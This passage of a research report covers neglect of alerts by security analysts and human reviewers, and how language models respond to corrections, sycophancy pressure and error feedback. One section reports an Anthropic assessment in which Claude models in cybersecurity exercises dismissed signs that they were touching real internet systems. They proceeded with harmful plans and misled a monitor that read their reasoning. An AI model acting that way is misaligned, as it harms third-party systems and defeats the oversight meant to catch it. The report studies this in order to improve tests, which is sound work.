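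The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two kinds of alert. Some are false alarms, with no security event to detect. Others, which analysts call *benign triggers*, are correct but have harmless causes. One analyst described rules that reliably detect outdated versions of Java at companies that know they run them and have decided to accept it. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% are benign triggers. In this report's terms, both kinds are non-actionable alarms, but only false alarms lower the channel's positive predictive value.

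Benign triggers are especially likely to cause neglect of useful signals, because they can look exactly like attacks. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table of data, and attackers try to slip such commands into websites, so every sale set off an alarm for this kind of attack. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because it might catch a real attacker. But an analyst who has closed hundreds of these alarms will probably also close one caused by a real attack, unless something in it besides the words "drop table" stands out.

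Several interviewees complained of "loosely written" signatures, broad rules meant to cover every variant of an attack. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites studies suggesting that unspecific rules cause analysts a great deal of unnecessary work.

Even so, the analysts said they started with the tools they trusted. They had "high respect" for alarms that combined evidence from several sources, and found the rules they had written for their own network effective. They had little respect for alarms from commercial tools that gave a one-sentence description and kept the detection logic secret. They seem to have neglected alarms selectively, based on the source and how much each alarm explained. However, this evidence is self-reported in interviews, and an analyst who had stopped noticing good alarms would not be able to report it.

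### What one centre's records show

Few centres let outsiders see their records, but for *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained 115.6 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. A security team of nine protects thousands of machines there. One network monitor produced the alerts between 2018 and 2022, and the researchers worked out what caused those from the last 578 days.

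| Reason for the alert | Alerts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% | A hijacked server scans other computers |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% | An outsider scans the network for weak points |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% | A security firm scans the network as an agreed test |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% | Could belong to any group, including missed attacks |

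At least 76% of these alerts correctly reported events that had taken place, but only one in about 13,000 was part of a successful attack. A centre like this could double the accuracy of its detection rules and still have almost as much noise. Automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day.

The 0.01% is also a misleading guide to how often something serious happens. All 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, 1,101 of them from one, so for the staff, the channel carried three important events in 19 months.

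The records show no attacks that the monitor reported and the staff missed. If noise on this scale always led to channel-wide neglect, there should have been some. The centre knew of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 and discovered seven of them through the monitor's alerts. Account holders or other sources reported the remaining four, for which the monitor had raised no relevant alert. One of the seven, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, produced a single alert on a day with 24,920 others. The centre had written rules to catch such mining after the monitor missed an earlier case, so this alert was probably of the kind that analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues they respect.

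This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the records can include only attacks that somebody noticed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if the monitor reported an attack and everyone ignored the alerts, those alerts would now be among the 3.4 million unknowns.

The largest attack also shows how hard it is to recognise neglect after the fact. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other machines. By 7:11, when an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off, the monitor had raised roughly 1,100 alerts about it. A typical machine there produced 0.14 alerts in four hours. The analysts on duty may have been ignoring scanning alerts in general, but the delay could equally be due to the hour, since the centre has fewer people on duty outside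 working hours and discovered most attacks during the working day.

The same attacker had also set off five scanning alerts in the month before the break-in, but nobody paid attention to them. Discounting these alerts was probably justified, because scans made up almost all of the failed attacks in the table and nothing suggested that these five would lead to anything worse.

### Target and the Washington Metro

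The standard example of an ignored alert is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a $1.6 million detection tool that Target had installed a few months earlier detected the thieves' malware. Analysts in Bangalore saw the alarm and escalated it to Target's security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee also concluded, in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), that Target appeared to have missed several automated warnings. Both accounts rely largely on press reports.

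The case shows that a correct and serious alarm can reach the people responsible and still have no effect, so better detection would not have been enough. Researchers often go further and use it to illustrate the effects of excessive noise. Wei and colleagues, for example, cite it as a case of "drowning in noise despite vendor alerts".

The published facts do not establish that noise caused the failure. The analysts in Bangalore heeded the alarm and escalated it, so the failure occurred after that. To blame noise, one would need to know how many other cases Bangalore had escalated that month, how many had turned out to be harmless, and what Minneapolis had done about them. If Minneapolis had acted on most of them, channel-wide neglect would be a poor explanation. Minneapolis might instead have been short of staff or unsure who should act. It might also have distrusted the new tool in particular,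 as Alahmadi and colleagues suggest. Target's staff had switched off the tool's ability to delete malware automatically, which fits distrust, but most centres avoid automatic responses because acting on a false alarm could disrupt the business.

An over-cautious sender can also create noise for the next receiver. Some interviewed practitioners said analysts at outside security firms pass too many alarms on to their customers for fear of missing a real threat. This looks diligent, but customers learn that an escalated alarm is usually nothing. It is unknown whether this happened between Bangalore and Minneapolis.

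A train collision on the Washington Metro on 22 June 2009 provides better evidence about noise. A train ran into the back of a stopped one, and nine people died. A track circuit, which detects whether a train is on a stretch of rail, had failed to register the stopped train, so the control system did not hold back the one behind it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the control centre routinely received so many track-circuit alarms that they had lost their meaning for controllers.

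This finding concerns the ordinary flow of alarms before the accident, which is unknown in the Target case. Alarms about dangerous faults arrived among many others of the same kind, so controllers had little chance to single them out. But they might still have responded at once to a different kind of signal on their consoles, such as a report of smoke in a tunnel. The collision is evidence that neglect can cover a whole type of alarm, but it does not show whether neglect spreads from one type to another.

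### Experiments on spread

Experiments can test whether neglect has spread by showing people one type of noise and then a useful signal of another type. In the Batman experiment described earlier, Vance and colleagues found that people who had dismissed fourteen score boxes were more likely to click through two security warnings that resembled the boxes. Across all four warnings, people also moved their cursors about 37% faster after the score boxes, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were paying less attention.

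A questionnaire afterwards suggests that some participants never noticed the warning. When the warning came fifteenth, people shown the request to install a browser extension were about 16 times as likely to have missed it as people shown either of the two warnings that looked different. This estimate is rough because each group had about 60 people. When the warning came first, the groups did not differ significantly in this way.

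Asking people about their attitudes is a poor test of whether neglect has spread, because people can believe that a type of warning is serious and still dismiss it by habit. In the same questionnaire, participants rated the location request as more worrying than the score box, whether they had seen it first or fifteenth. Yet those who saw it fifteenth clicked through it nearly twice as often as those who saw it first.

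The experiment leaves some doubt about whether the habit spread because the warnings looked like the score boxes or because people responded to both in the same way. Participants clicked to dismiss the score boxes and to answer all four warnings, but click-through rose significantly only for the two warnings that looked like the boxes. A shared click therefore does not seem to be enough to spread the habit, although few people clicked through the other two warnings in any position, so a small effect would have been hard to detect. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues designed a brain-imaging study to test whether the habit spreads less to warnings that people do not dismiss with a click.

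The later article by Vance and colleagues (2025) supports a role for both features. It used two field experiments and functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Imaging suits this question because a weak brain response to a warning someone has never seen suggests that the habituation came from something other than repeated exposure to that warning. But imaging does not show whether the person would ignore the warning, so the field experiments matter more to someone running a channel.

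The 2018 study by Vance and colleagues, which included both brain imaging and the app-store experiment, did not test whether ordinary notifications weaken the response to warnings of another type. Its imaging results are therefore not evidence that neglect spreads.

Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, studied whether people's trust in one automated aid affects their trust in another. Participants in a simulated flight task had to keep a moving target in their sights while watching several gauges. Automated aids, only some of them perfectly reliable, alerted them to problems with the gauges. Participants treated a perfectly reliable aid in much the same way as an unreliable one next to it, whereas people who judged each aid separately would be expected to rely more on the perfect one.

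Neglect can spread this way without long exposure to a repeated stimulus. People seem to have formed one opinion of the whole system, which may be reasonable when they have little evidence about each part. An operator who adds a poor detector to a good monitor can therefore make people respond less to flags that already worked well. The aids in the experiment served similar gauges in one task, so the result may not hold for signals that people can easily attribute to different sources.

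### Where neglect may stop

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, even though both come from the same agent in the same session. This gap is the clearest sign that people can neglect one kind of request without neglecting others. If users had stopped paying attention to everything Claude asked them, they would be unlikely to reject so many plans. Anthropic interprets the difference as evidence that users scrutinise plans more than individual commands.

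But the two rates would also differ if plans needed changing more often. Suppose users reject 90% of the plans and commands that deserve it, and no others. If 43% of plans and 3.3% of commands deserve rejection, users will reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands while paying equal attention to both. Now suppose 15% of commands deserve rejection and users catch only a fifth of them. They will again reject 3% of commands, but this time because they are neglecting the prompts.

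Plans probably do need changing more often than commands. A plan can contain a dozen decisions, and a user may reject it over any one of them, or because reading it makes them realise they want something else. Most commands carry out a step the user has already requested, and Anthropic's automated classifier rarely flags them as dangerous. At the payroll company Gusto, the classifier blocked an action in about 10% of sessions. If each session had 20 actions and each affected session had one block, the classifier would be blocking 0.5% of actions.

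The planted-command experiment makes neglect of the prompts seem more likely again, since most testers approved a command that clearly deserved refusal. This shows that the prompts gave poor protection, but the experiment didn't test plan review, because nobody planted dangerous steps in plans. Users who reject many plans because of the design or the scope might still overlook a step that deletes the backups.

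If users do examine plans more carefully than permission prompts, then coming from the same sender in the same window is not enough to make neglect spread from prompts to plans. Plans also arrive less often than prompts, look different, take longer to read and invite a written reply, and any of these differences could explain the extra care. A designer who made an important permission prompt look like a plan, but changed nothing else, might therefore copy the wrong feature.

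### A test across signal types

When users rarely make changes in response to a type of signal, they may be ignoring it, or there may be little that needs changing. An operator can tell these apart by planting the same danger in each type of signal. In Claude Code, the danger might be a command that deletes a database's backups just before a risky change to the database. Some users would see it as a step in a plan, and others would see it in a permission prompt.

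Equally serious signals may still differ in how hard they are to catch, because a plan describes the deletion in plain English and a command may not. The alert colleagues who try out the cases beforehand can provide a baseline for each version. Suppose they catch 95% of the planted plans and 80% of the planted prompts, and ordinary users catch 76% and 16%. Users then reach 80% of the baseline for plans but only 20% for prompts, so their neglect of prompts has mostly not spread to plans. If users caught only 19% of the planted plans, they would be at 20% of the baseline for both, and the 39% rejection rate would have been falsely reassuring.

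This comparison shows where people miss signals, but not whether noise causes them to. To find out, the operator can randomly assign reviewers to a noisy or a quiet version of the same channel for a few weeks and then plant signals in both. The quiet group needs other work to fill the time it saves, or a difference in workload could explain the result. The table gives invented results for a queue of flags from an agent monitor.

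| Planted signal | Caught by quiet group | Caught by noisy group | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as the noise | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Useful type that looks like the noise | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Useful type with its own look | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Useful type that looks like the noise, in a separate queue | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

Here neglect has spread to useful flags that both look like the noisy ones and share their queue. Either changing how the useful flags look or moving them to a separate queue would prevent most of the damage. If the useful type had fallen by only 5 points in every row, the reviewers would be neglecting only the noisy type, and the operator could let them continue or remove that type. If all four rows had fallen by 40 points, the cause would have to be something the rows share, such as tiredness or distrust of the monitor. Planting the same flags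 under another monitor's name would help distinguish tiredness from distrust, because tired reviewers would miss those flags too.

Such a test needs more planted signals than a simple comparison of two periods. By the formula given earlier, 39 signals per group are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 50%. Showing that the rate for one type has fallen by 30 points more than the rate for another requires four groups (two types in each of two conditions) and roughly twice as many signals in each, or about 80. Reviewers who normally see a certain flag once a month will become suspicious if they see several in one week, so the operator should spread planted flags of rare types over many reviewers and give each person only one.

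## Testing whether a model still takes in corrections and warnings

Planted signals can test both people and models, but models are much easier to test because a tester can run thousands of cases in a day and start each one in a new conversation. Many of these tests count only one kind of mistake, though. They give the model a wrong correction and record whether it abandons a right answer, so a model that rejects every correction gets a perfect score. Lee (2026) points out in *Room to Reconsider* that researchers rarely also report how often the same pressure leads a model to fix a wrong answer.

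A test that counts both mistakes has four steps:

1. Ask each question without a correction and record the answer. Then ask again without adding anything, to see how often the answer changes anyway.
2. Where the model was right, give it a wrong correction. Where it was wrong, give it a right one in the same words.
3. Attribute the same corrections to different sources, such as a user, an expert and a tool, and state how often each source is right.
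4. Report separately how often the model yields to wrong corrections and how often it refuses right ones.

The table shows invented results for three models.

| Model | Yields to wrong corrections | Refuses right corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 5% | 90% |
| Credulous | 90% | 5% |
| Discerning | 10% | 15% |

A test with only wrong corrections would rank the stubborn model first, and its over-correction would show up only in the last column.

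Refusing a right correction is sometimes reasonable, for example if a user asserts the right answer without evidence and the model has good grounds for another. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore judge a revision by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be correct. Bayes' rule gives a rough standard. Let *p* be the model's confidence in its own answer and *r* the share of questions that the source gets right. If the source's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and all the other options are equally likely in both cases, the model should

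switch to the source's answer if *r* > *p*

Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives A a 70% chance and each of the others 10%. If a source that is right 90% of the time names B, the probability of B rises to 75% and the model should switch. If the source is right half the time, B rises only to 25%. If it is right 20% of the time, B falls to 8%, because the source does worse than random guessing. As in the off-switch game, deferring makes sense only if the other party is reliable enough. The standard also depends on the model's confidence being accurate, since a model that was certain of all its wrong answers could refuse every correction and still meet it.

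### Resisting users and resisting better sources

Shapira and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions about academic subjects to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and varied who endorsed it. Models followed false claims from every type of source, but far more often from an apparently credible source than from the user. They also followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

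A wish to please the user cannot easily explain these results. The researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases, even though separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer.

However, the models did not distinguish very carefully between sources. A real result from a lookup tool was among the most influential sources, but a user's claim that the tool had returned the same answer influenced most models nearly as much. An operator who wants a model to give more weight to its tools than to its users should include such second-hand reports in the test.

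To test whether models that resist users also resist better sources, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong and had the user or the source endorse the right answer. These made up half of the questions. Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the position came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%.

A trustworthy source raised Opus 5's adoption rate by only six percentage points, to 27%. Since half of the assertions were right, Opus 5 refused at least 46% of the right answers from that source. Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake by adopting 98% of the source's assertions, including at least 96% of the wrong ones. In a test that covered only users, Opus 5 would have appeared much better than Sonnet 5.

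Opus 5's refusals look like over-correction, but the comparison does not show their cause. Opus 5 may be more confident in its first answers, which would make any contradiction less persuasive. The researchers avoided this problem by also comparing each model with itself before and after applying measures against sycophancy. These included instructions that mentioned only the user, such as telling the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses. On two smaller models with public weights, they also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity.

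These measures also made the models less willing to accept answers from the trustworthy source. The more a measure reduced agreement with the user, the more it reduced agreement with the source, with a correlation of 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the two smaller ones. A correlation does not show which drop was larger, so some of the measures may still be worth using. A developer would have to measure both drops to find out.

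### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Two behaviours can rise and fall together without sharing a mechanism. To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues searched the two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for weights that supported sycophancy. For each model, they collected 512 cases in which a user's unsupported claim or doubt had made it give up a right answer. They then estimated how much less likely these responses would be if each weight were set to zero. They left the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers unchanged and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero, about one in ten million of the model's weights. The search used no examples of claims from sources other than the user.

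The middle two rows of the table give the shift in the log-odds of an answer after a source described as reliable endorses it. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up under pressure from the user | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Shift towards a right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
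| Shift towards a wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Score on a general knowledge test (MMLU) | 57.0% | 57.7% | 67.9% | 64.3% |

Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the models had almost no effect on sycophancy. The targeted removal left most general abilities close to their original level, and the models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt. The damage was therefore fairly specific to revising answers. The targeted removal did not consistently make the models more discerning about which answers to accept. In Llama, a reliable source's right answers lost more influence than its wrong ones (53% against 40%), while in Qwen they lost less (25% against 36%).

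The researchers then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. About 30% of the selected weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama were also in the sycophancy set. For comparison, two searches for sycophancy with different examples shared 70% and 85% of their weights in the two models, while a search based on recalling facts shared only about 1% with the sycophancy set. So the two behaviours seem to rely partly on the same weights, which would explain why suppressing one tends to weaken the other.

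The experiment does not show that the models learned this shared mechanism from noisy feedback. The researchers stated each source's reliability in the prompt, so the models were never exposed to a channel that was often wrong. Nobody compared the weights before and after such exposure. One-sided training against sycophancy can cause over-correction, but the shared weights could equally have developed earlier, during training on ordinary text in which later statements correct earlier ones. It is unknown whether much larger frontier models share weights in the same way.

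### Room to reason

Shapira and colleagues told the models to return only the letter of their answer. Lee found that the length allowed for a model's reply can change the result of a test. Lee gave four small models multiple-choice questions, then challenged them with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could reply before giving a final answer, and Lee varied the reply's maximum length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The table shows the results for two of the models on general knowledge questions.

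| Model and reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

The challenge seemed useless or harmful when replies were short. With longer replies, both models corrected many more of their wrong answers, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. A third model, OLMo-2 7B, never changed its answer when it had to reply immediately, so it would have passed a sycophancy test under that condition. When allowed 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones.

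Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If *c* is the share of wrong answers it repairs and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, Lee shows that challenging every answer raises accuracy only if

initial accuracy < *c* / (*c* + *k*)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the limit is 43.2 / 56.8, or 76%, so it gained from its starting point of 66%. A model that is right 95% of the time gains only if its rate of correcting wrong answers is more than 19 times its rate of abandoning right ones. Objecting to every answer is therefore a poor way to improve a strong model, even if the model takes each objection seriously.

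Lee also looked for an internal cause common to both kinds of change. With short replies, the internal activity that predicted which wrong answers a model would correct also helped predict which right answers it would abandon, as if both came from a single tendency to change answers. With full replies, that activity predicted nothing beyond what the model's confidence already did. Lee concludes that the conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction comes partly from tests that cut reasoning short.

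If this is also true of frontier models, the trade-off that Shapira and colleagues found may shrink when models can reason at greater length. But Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the challenge included no evidence. Repeating the frontier-model test with longer replies would show whether the trade-off remains.

### What the correction contains

Reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model does not know. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, and the model got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then kept these first answers the same and varied the next message.

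| Next message | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Says the answer is wrong, with no alternative | 12 of 81 | 71 of 119 |
| States the right answer | 57 of 81 | 10 of 119 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 of 81 | 77 of 119 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the right one | 65 of 81 | 15 of 119 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states another wrong one | 0 of 81 | 30 of 119 |

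When the message only stated an answer, the model corrected 70% of its errors if that answer was right and lost 65% of its right answers if that answer was wrong. It seems to have adopted whatever answer it was given. When the message also said the model was wrong, it corrected 80% of its errors and lost 25% of its right answers, so it seems to have been much better at telling good corrections from bad ones. A test that used only one of these wordings could therefore be badly misleading. Some of the losses after a right answer were probably scoring errors, since the model's first answer had already been correct.

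The model also rarely corrected the 81 errors without new information. Asking it to answer again, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Telling it the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording. Across four models, a sentence retrieved from a reference document corrected 67–76% of such errors if it contained the answer, and at most 12% if it did not.

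A model that keeps a wrong answer after a vague objection may not have a better one. A tester should count keeping a wrong answer as a refusal only if the correction gave the model enough information to find the right one. Vague objections test something different, but they are still worth including because users often make them.

### What a model loses by discounting feedback

Users can notice problems that a model would miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve flawed responses, with and without feedback. In one experiment, another model had inserted an error into a good response and written feedback about it. For example, it could remove a condition from a database command so that the command deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. In a second experiment, the feedback came from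 real conversations.

| Model and type of problem | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The weaker model gained more from feedback, but feedback helped even Gemini. Gemini was told to improve the response whether or not it received feedback, and it left 30% of the real problems unresolved without feedback and 11% with it. If it had learned to disregard users, it would have lost this benefit.

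This does not mean that a model should accept all feedback. An automated filter classified only 47.9% of the real feedback as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest expressed personal preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. The results for real conversations are less certain than those for inserted errors. An automated judge decided whether each response addressed the feedback, a method that favours responses written with the feedback in view. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.81 for inserted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

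Automated judges can also make useful feedback look worthless. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took real cases where a model fixed the problem only when it had feedback, and asked a judge whether the response with feedback or the one without was better. In 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen, the judge chose the response that fixed the problem. A developer who relied on such a judge could dismiss user feedback as noise and stop using it.

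### Failures that are not discounting

A model may fail to act on a correction that it has not dismissed. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama models up to ten more chances to solve problems they had got wrong. After each failure, another model that had the right answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models remained 15–25% below what they could have reached by using all the feedback.

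An automated annotator classified the errors that two versions of Claude still made on four of the tests. Depending on the test and version, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model failed to use clear and accurate feedback. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback.

This resistance does not necessarily mean that the models discounted the feedback. With feedback, both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, but no model exceeded 20% accuracy when the researchers changed the task to follow the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic. If the models had been dismissing feedback as unreliable, they should have done so on both tasks. They more likely could not carry out the unfamiliar steps, though the feedback on the hexadecimal task was also worse.

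Jiang and colleagues found that neither the models' confidence nor their familiarity with the subject explained the resistance, and its cause remains unknown. Making the models avoid answers they had already tried helped but did not close the gap. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

Agents can repeat mistakes for the even simpler reason that seeing a tool call fail can make a model more likely to choose it again. When a call fails, the agent's software usually adds the call and the error message to the conversation so that the agent can try something else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the one that would fail rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the models had seen it fail.

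To check whether the models had learned to ignore error messages, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had been recorded. The models still became much more likely to repeat the call. About 83% of the increase came from the presence of the call's text, which the models tended to copy. The content of the error message made little difference, and in a program-repair task it slightly discouraged repetition. An instruction not to repeat failed calls had almost no effect on the probability of repetition. Replacing the call's text with a short description of the failure removed most of the increase.

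The small models made poor use of the error messages because they copied earlier calls, not because earlier messages had been unreliable. A tester can distinguish copying from discounting by showing the model the same call with a success message, a failure message and a neutral one. A model that is copying will repeat the call after all three. To test for discounting, the tester can show the model a series of false error messages, then check whether it responds less to a true one. Gumaan did not do this. Within each family of models, the larger ones copied less, so the result may not apply to frontier agents.

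### When context changes how a model reads a warning

An assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 describes a case that is harder to classify. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Their tool outputs contained many signs of this, which the models could recognise but often failed to take seriously.

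Anthropic showed each output to a separate copy of the same model, without the rest of the conversation. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original session, about 1% of the model's actions came with written reasoning that the evidence was real, 72% with reasoning that it was part of the simulation, and 27% with no reasoning about the question. For an internal research model, the share judged real was 66% when the outputs were shown alone and 31% in the original session.

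These gaps probably overstate the bias. The separate copies had not been told they were in a simulation, so they lacked a legitimate reason to doubt the signs. They were also asked directly whether each output was real, whereas Mythos 5 had to raise the question itself. This second difference matters less for the research model, because its figures come from a period when it was already debating whether the internet was real.

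In further experiments, Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan, and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays with or without the clearer signs. A test that only checked whether the model mentioned the warning would have missed this. Explicitly stating that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, though in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

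The timing of a warning also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that Mythos 5 must not interact with any system outside its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. A test that always places warnings immediately before the decision will therefore overestimate how well they work in a long session, so testers should place some of them several turns earlier.

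Mythos 5 also became less likely over time to acknowledge that it might be affecting real systems. When Anthropic paused the session at different points and asked, the share of answers that did so fell from a peak of about 88% to about 15% within roughly 200 actions. This looks like habituation, but the model's own arguments that everything was simulated were also accumulating in the conversation. The software twice replaced the conversation history with a shorter version. The share fell to nearly zero after the first replacement and rose to about 40% after the second, so shortening the history does not reliably reverse the decline.

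Anthropic found no definitive cause in the models' training. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2–3% of Mythos 5's training episodes but did not become more common during training, which suggests that training did not directly reward them. Newer models showed less of the bias. None of the findings suggests that a history of false warnings caused it. A drive to finish the task more plausibly explains it, at least for the research model. When new instructions allowed that model to abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone.

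Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, because it accepted the claim there that the systems were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and tool outputs, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the research model's case, though, the monitor did worse without the reasoning and flagged nothing. Operators should therefore test a monitor with and without the model's reasoning.

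## Training a model without teaching it to ignore corrections

If every challenge to a model's answers during training is wrong, the model earns no more reward for checking challenges than for rejecting them all. Adding a few valid challenges may not help, because rejecting every challenge can still earn more reward than judging each one.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 challenges to the model's answers, 900 of them wrong and 100 valid. The model earns a point if it keeps its answer after a wrong challenge or changes it after a valid one. A model that never changes its answer scores 900. A model that judges both kinds with 80% accuracy scores 720 on the wrong challenges and 80 on the valid ones, or 800 in total. Training will therefore favour never changing an answer over fairly good judgement. With 500 challenges of each kind, a model that never changes its answer scores only 500,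 while one that judges with 80% accuracy still scores 800.

In general, judging earns more than a blanket habit only if

accuracy of judgement > share of the commoner kind of challenge

When 90% of challenges are wrong, a model has to judge more than 90% of them correctly to score higher than it would by rejecting them all. Likewise, if 90% were valid, a model with 80% accuracy would score higher by accepting everything. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used this effect to make models sycophantic on purpose. They fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right, and then selected the models that went on to confirm wrong answers too.

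A model may be better at recognising one kind of challenge than the other. If *h* is the share of valid challenges it accepts, *f* the share of wrong ones it accepts and *q* the share of all challenges that are wrong, judging beats blanket refusal when

*h* / *f* > *q* / (1 − *q*)

When 90% of challenges are wrong, the model must be more than nine times as likely to accept a valid challenge as a wrong one for most of the challenges it accepts to be valid. The model in the example accepts 80% of valid challenges and 20% of wrong ones, so it is only four times as likely.

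A developer who has few valid corrections can give each one more weight. If accepting a valid correction earns *w* points, never changing still scores 900, accepting everything scores 100*w*, and judging each correction scores 720 + 80*w*. Judging is best for any weight between 2.25 and 36, so the weight does not have to be exact. If the model's accuracy is only 60%, the range shrinks to between 6 and 13.5. If a model judges poorly at the start of training, the developer therefore has to choose the weight more carefully then than later.

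The weight should also reflect how much harm each of the two mistakes does in use. If 90% of real challenges are wrong, a model with 80% accuracy makes 200 mistakes per 1,000 challenges, twice as many as a model that rejects every challenge. But it also accepts 80 valid corrections that the other model would reject. This is worthwhile if rejecting a valid correction does more than 2.25 times as much harm as giving up a right answer.

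A poor balance may be hard to fix late in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If a model has stopped accepting corrections, it no longer produces responses that accept them, so training has none to reward. This resembles learned irrelevance in people.

### Balancing the two kinds of correction

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, provided early evidence that balance matters. They built their training data from discussions of trivia questions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

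1. Both models answered a question separately, then discussed it. A discussion could last up to four turns.
2. At each turn, the model wrote several alternative replies under different instructions. Some instructions told it to persuade with logic, emotion or claims of expertise. Others told it to stick to its answer or to defer. The alternatives formed a branching tree of possible conversations.
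3. Each reply scored one point if its answer was right, plus all the points of the replies that followed from it. A reply that said only "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to right answers later.
4. The researchers compared alternative replies at the same point in a conversation and trained models to prefer the one with the higher score.

There were more examples of rightly resisting a correction than of rightly accepting one, so the researchers discarded some of the resisting examples to balance the two kinds. They also trained versions of the model on only one kind. They tested every version on new discussions, where the model should keep a right answer in half the cases and correct a wrong one in the other half.

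| Further training | Llama 8B: right answers kept | Llama 8B: wrong answers corrected | Llama 70B: right answers kept | Llama 70B: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both, balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

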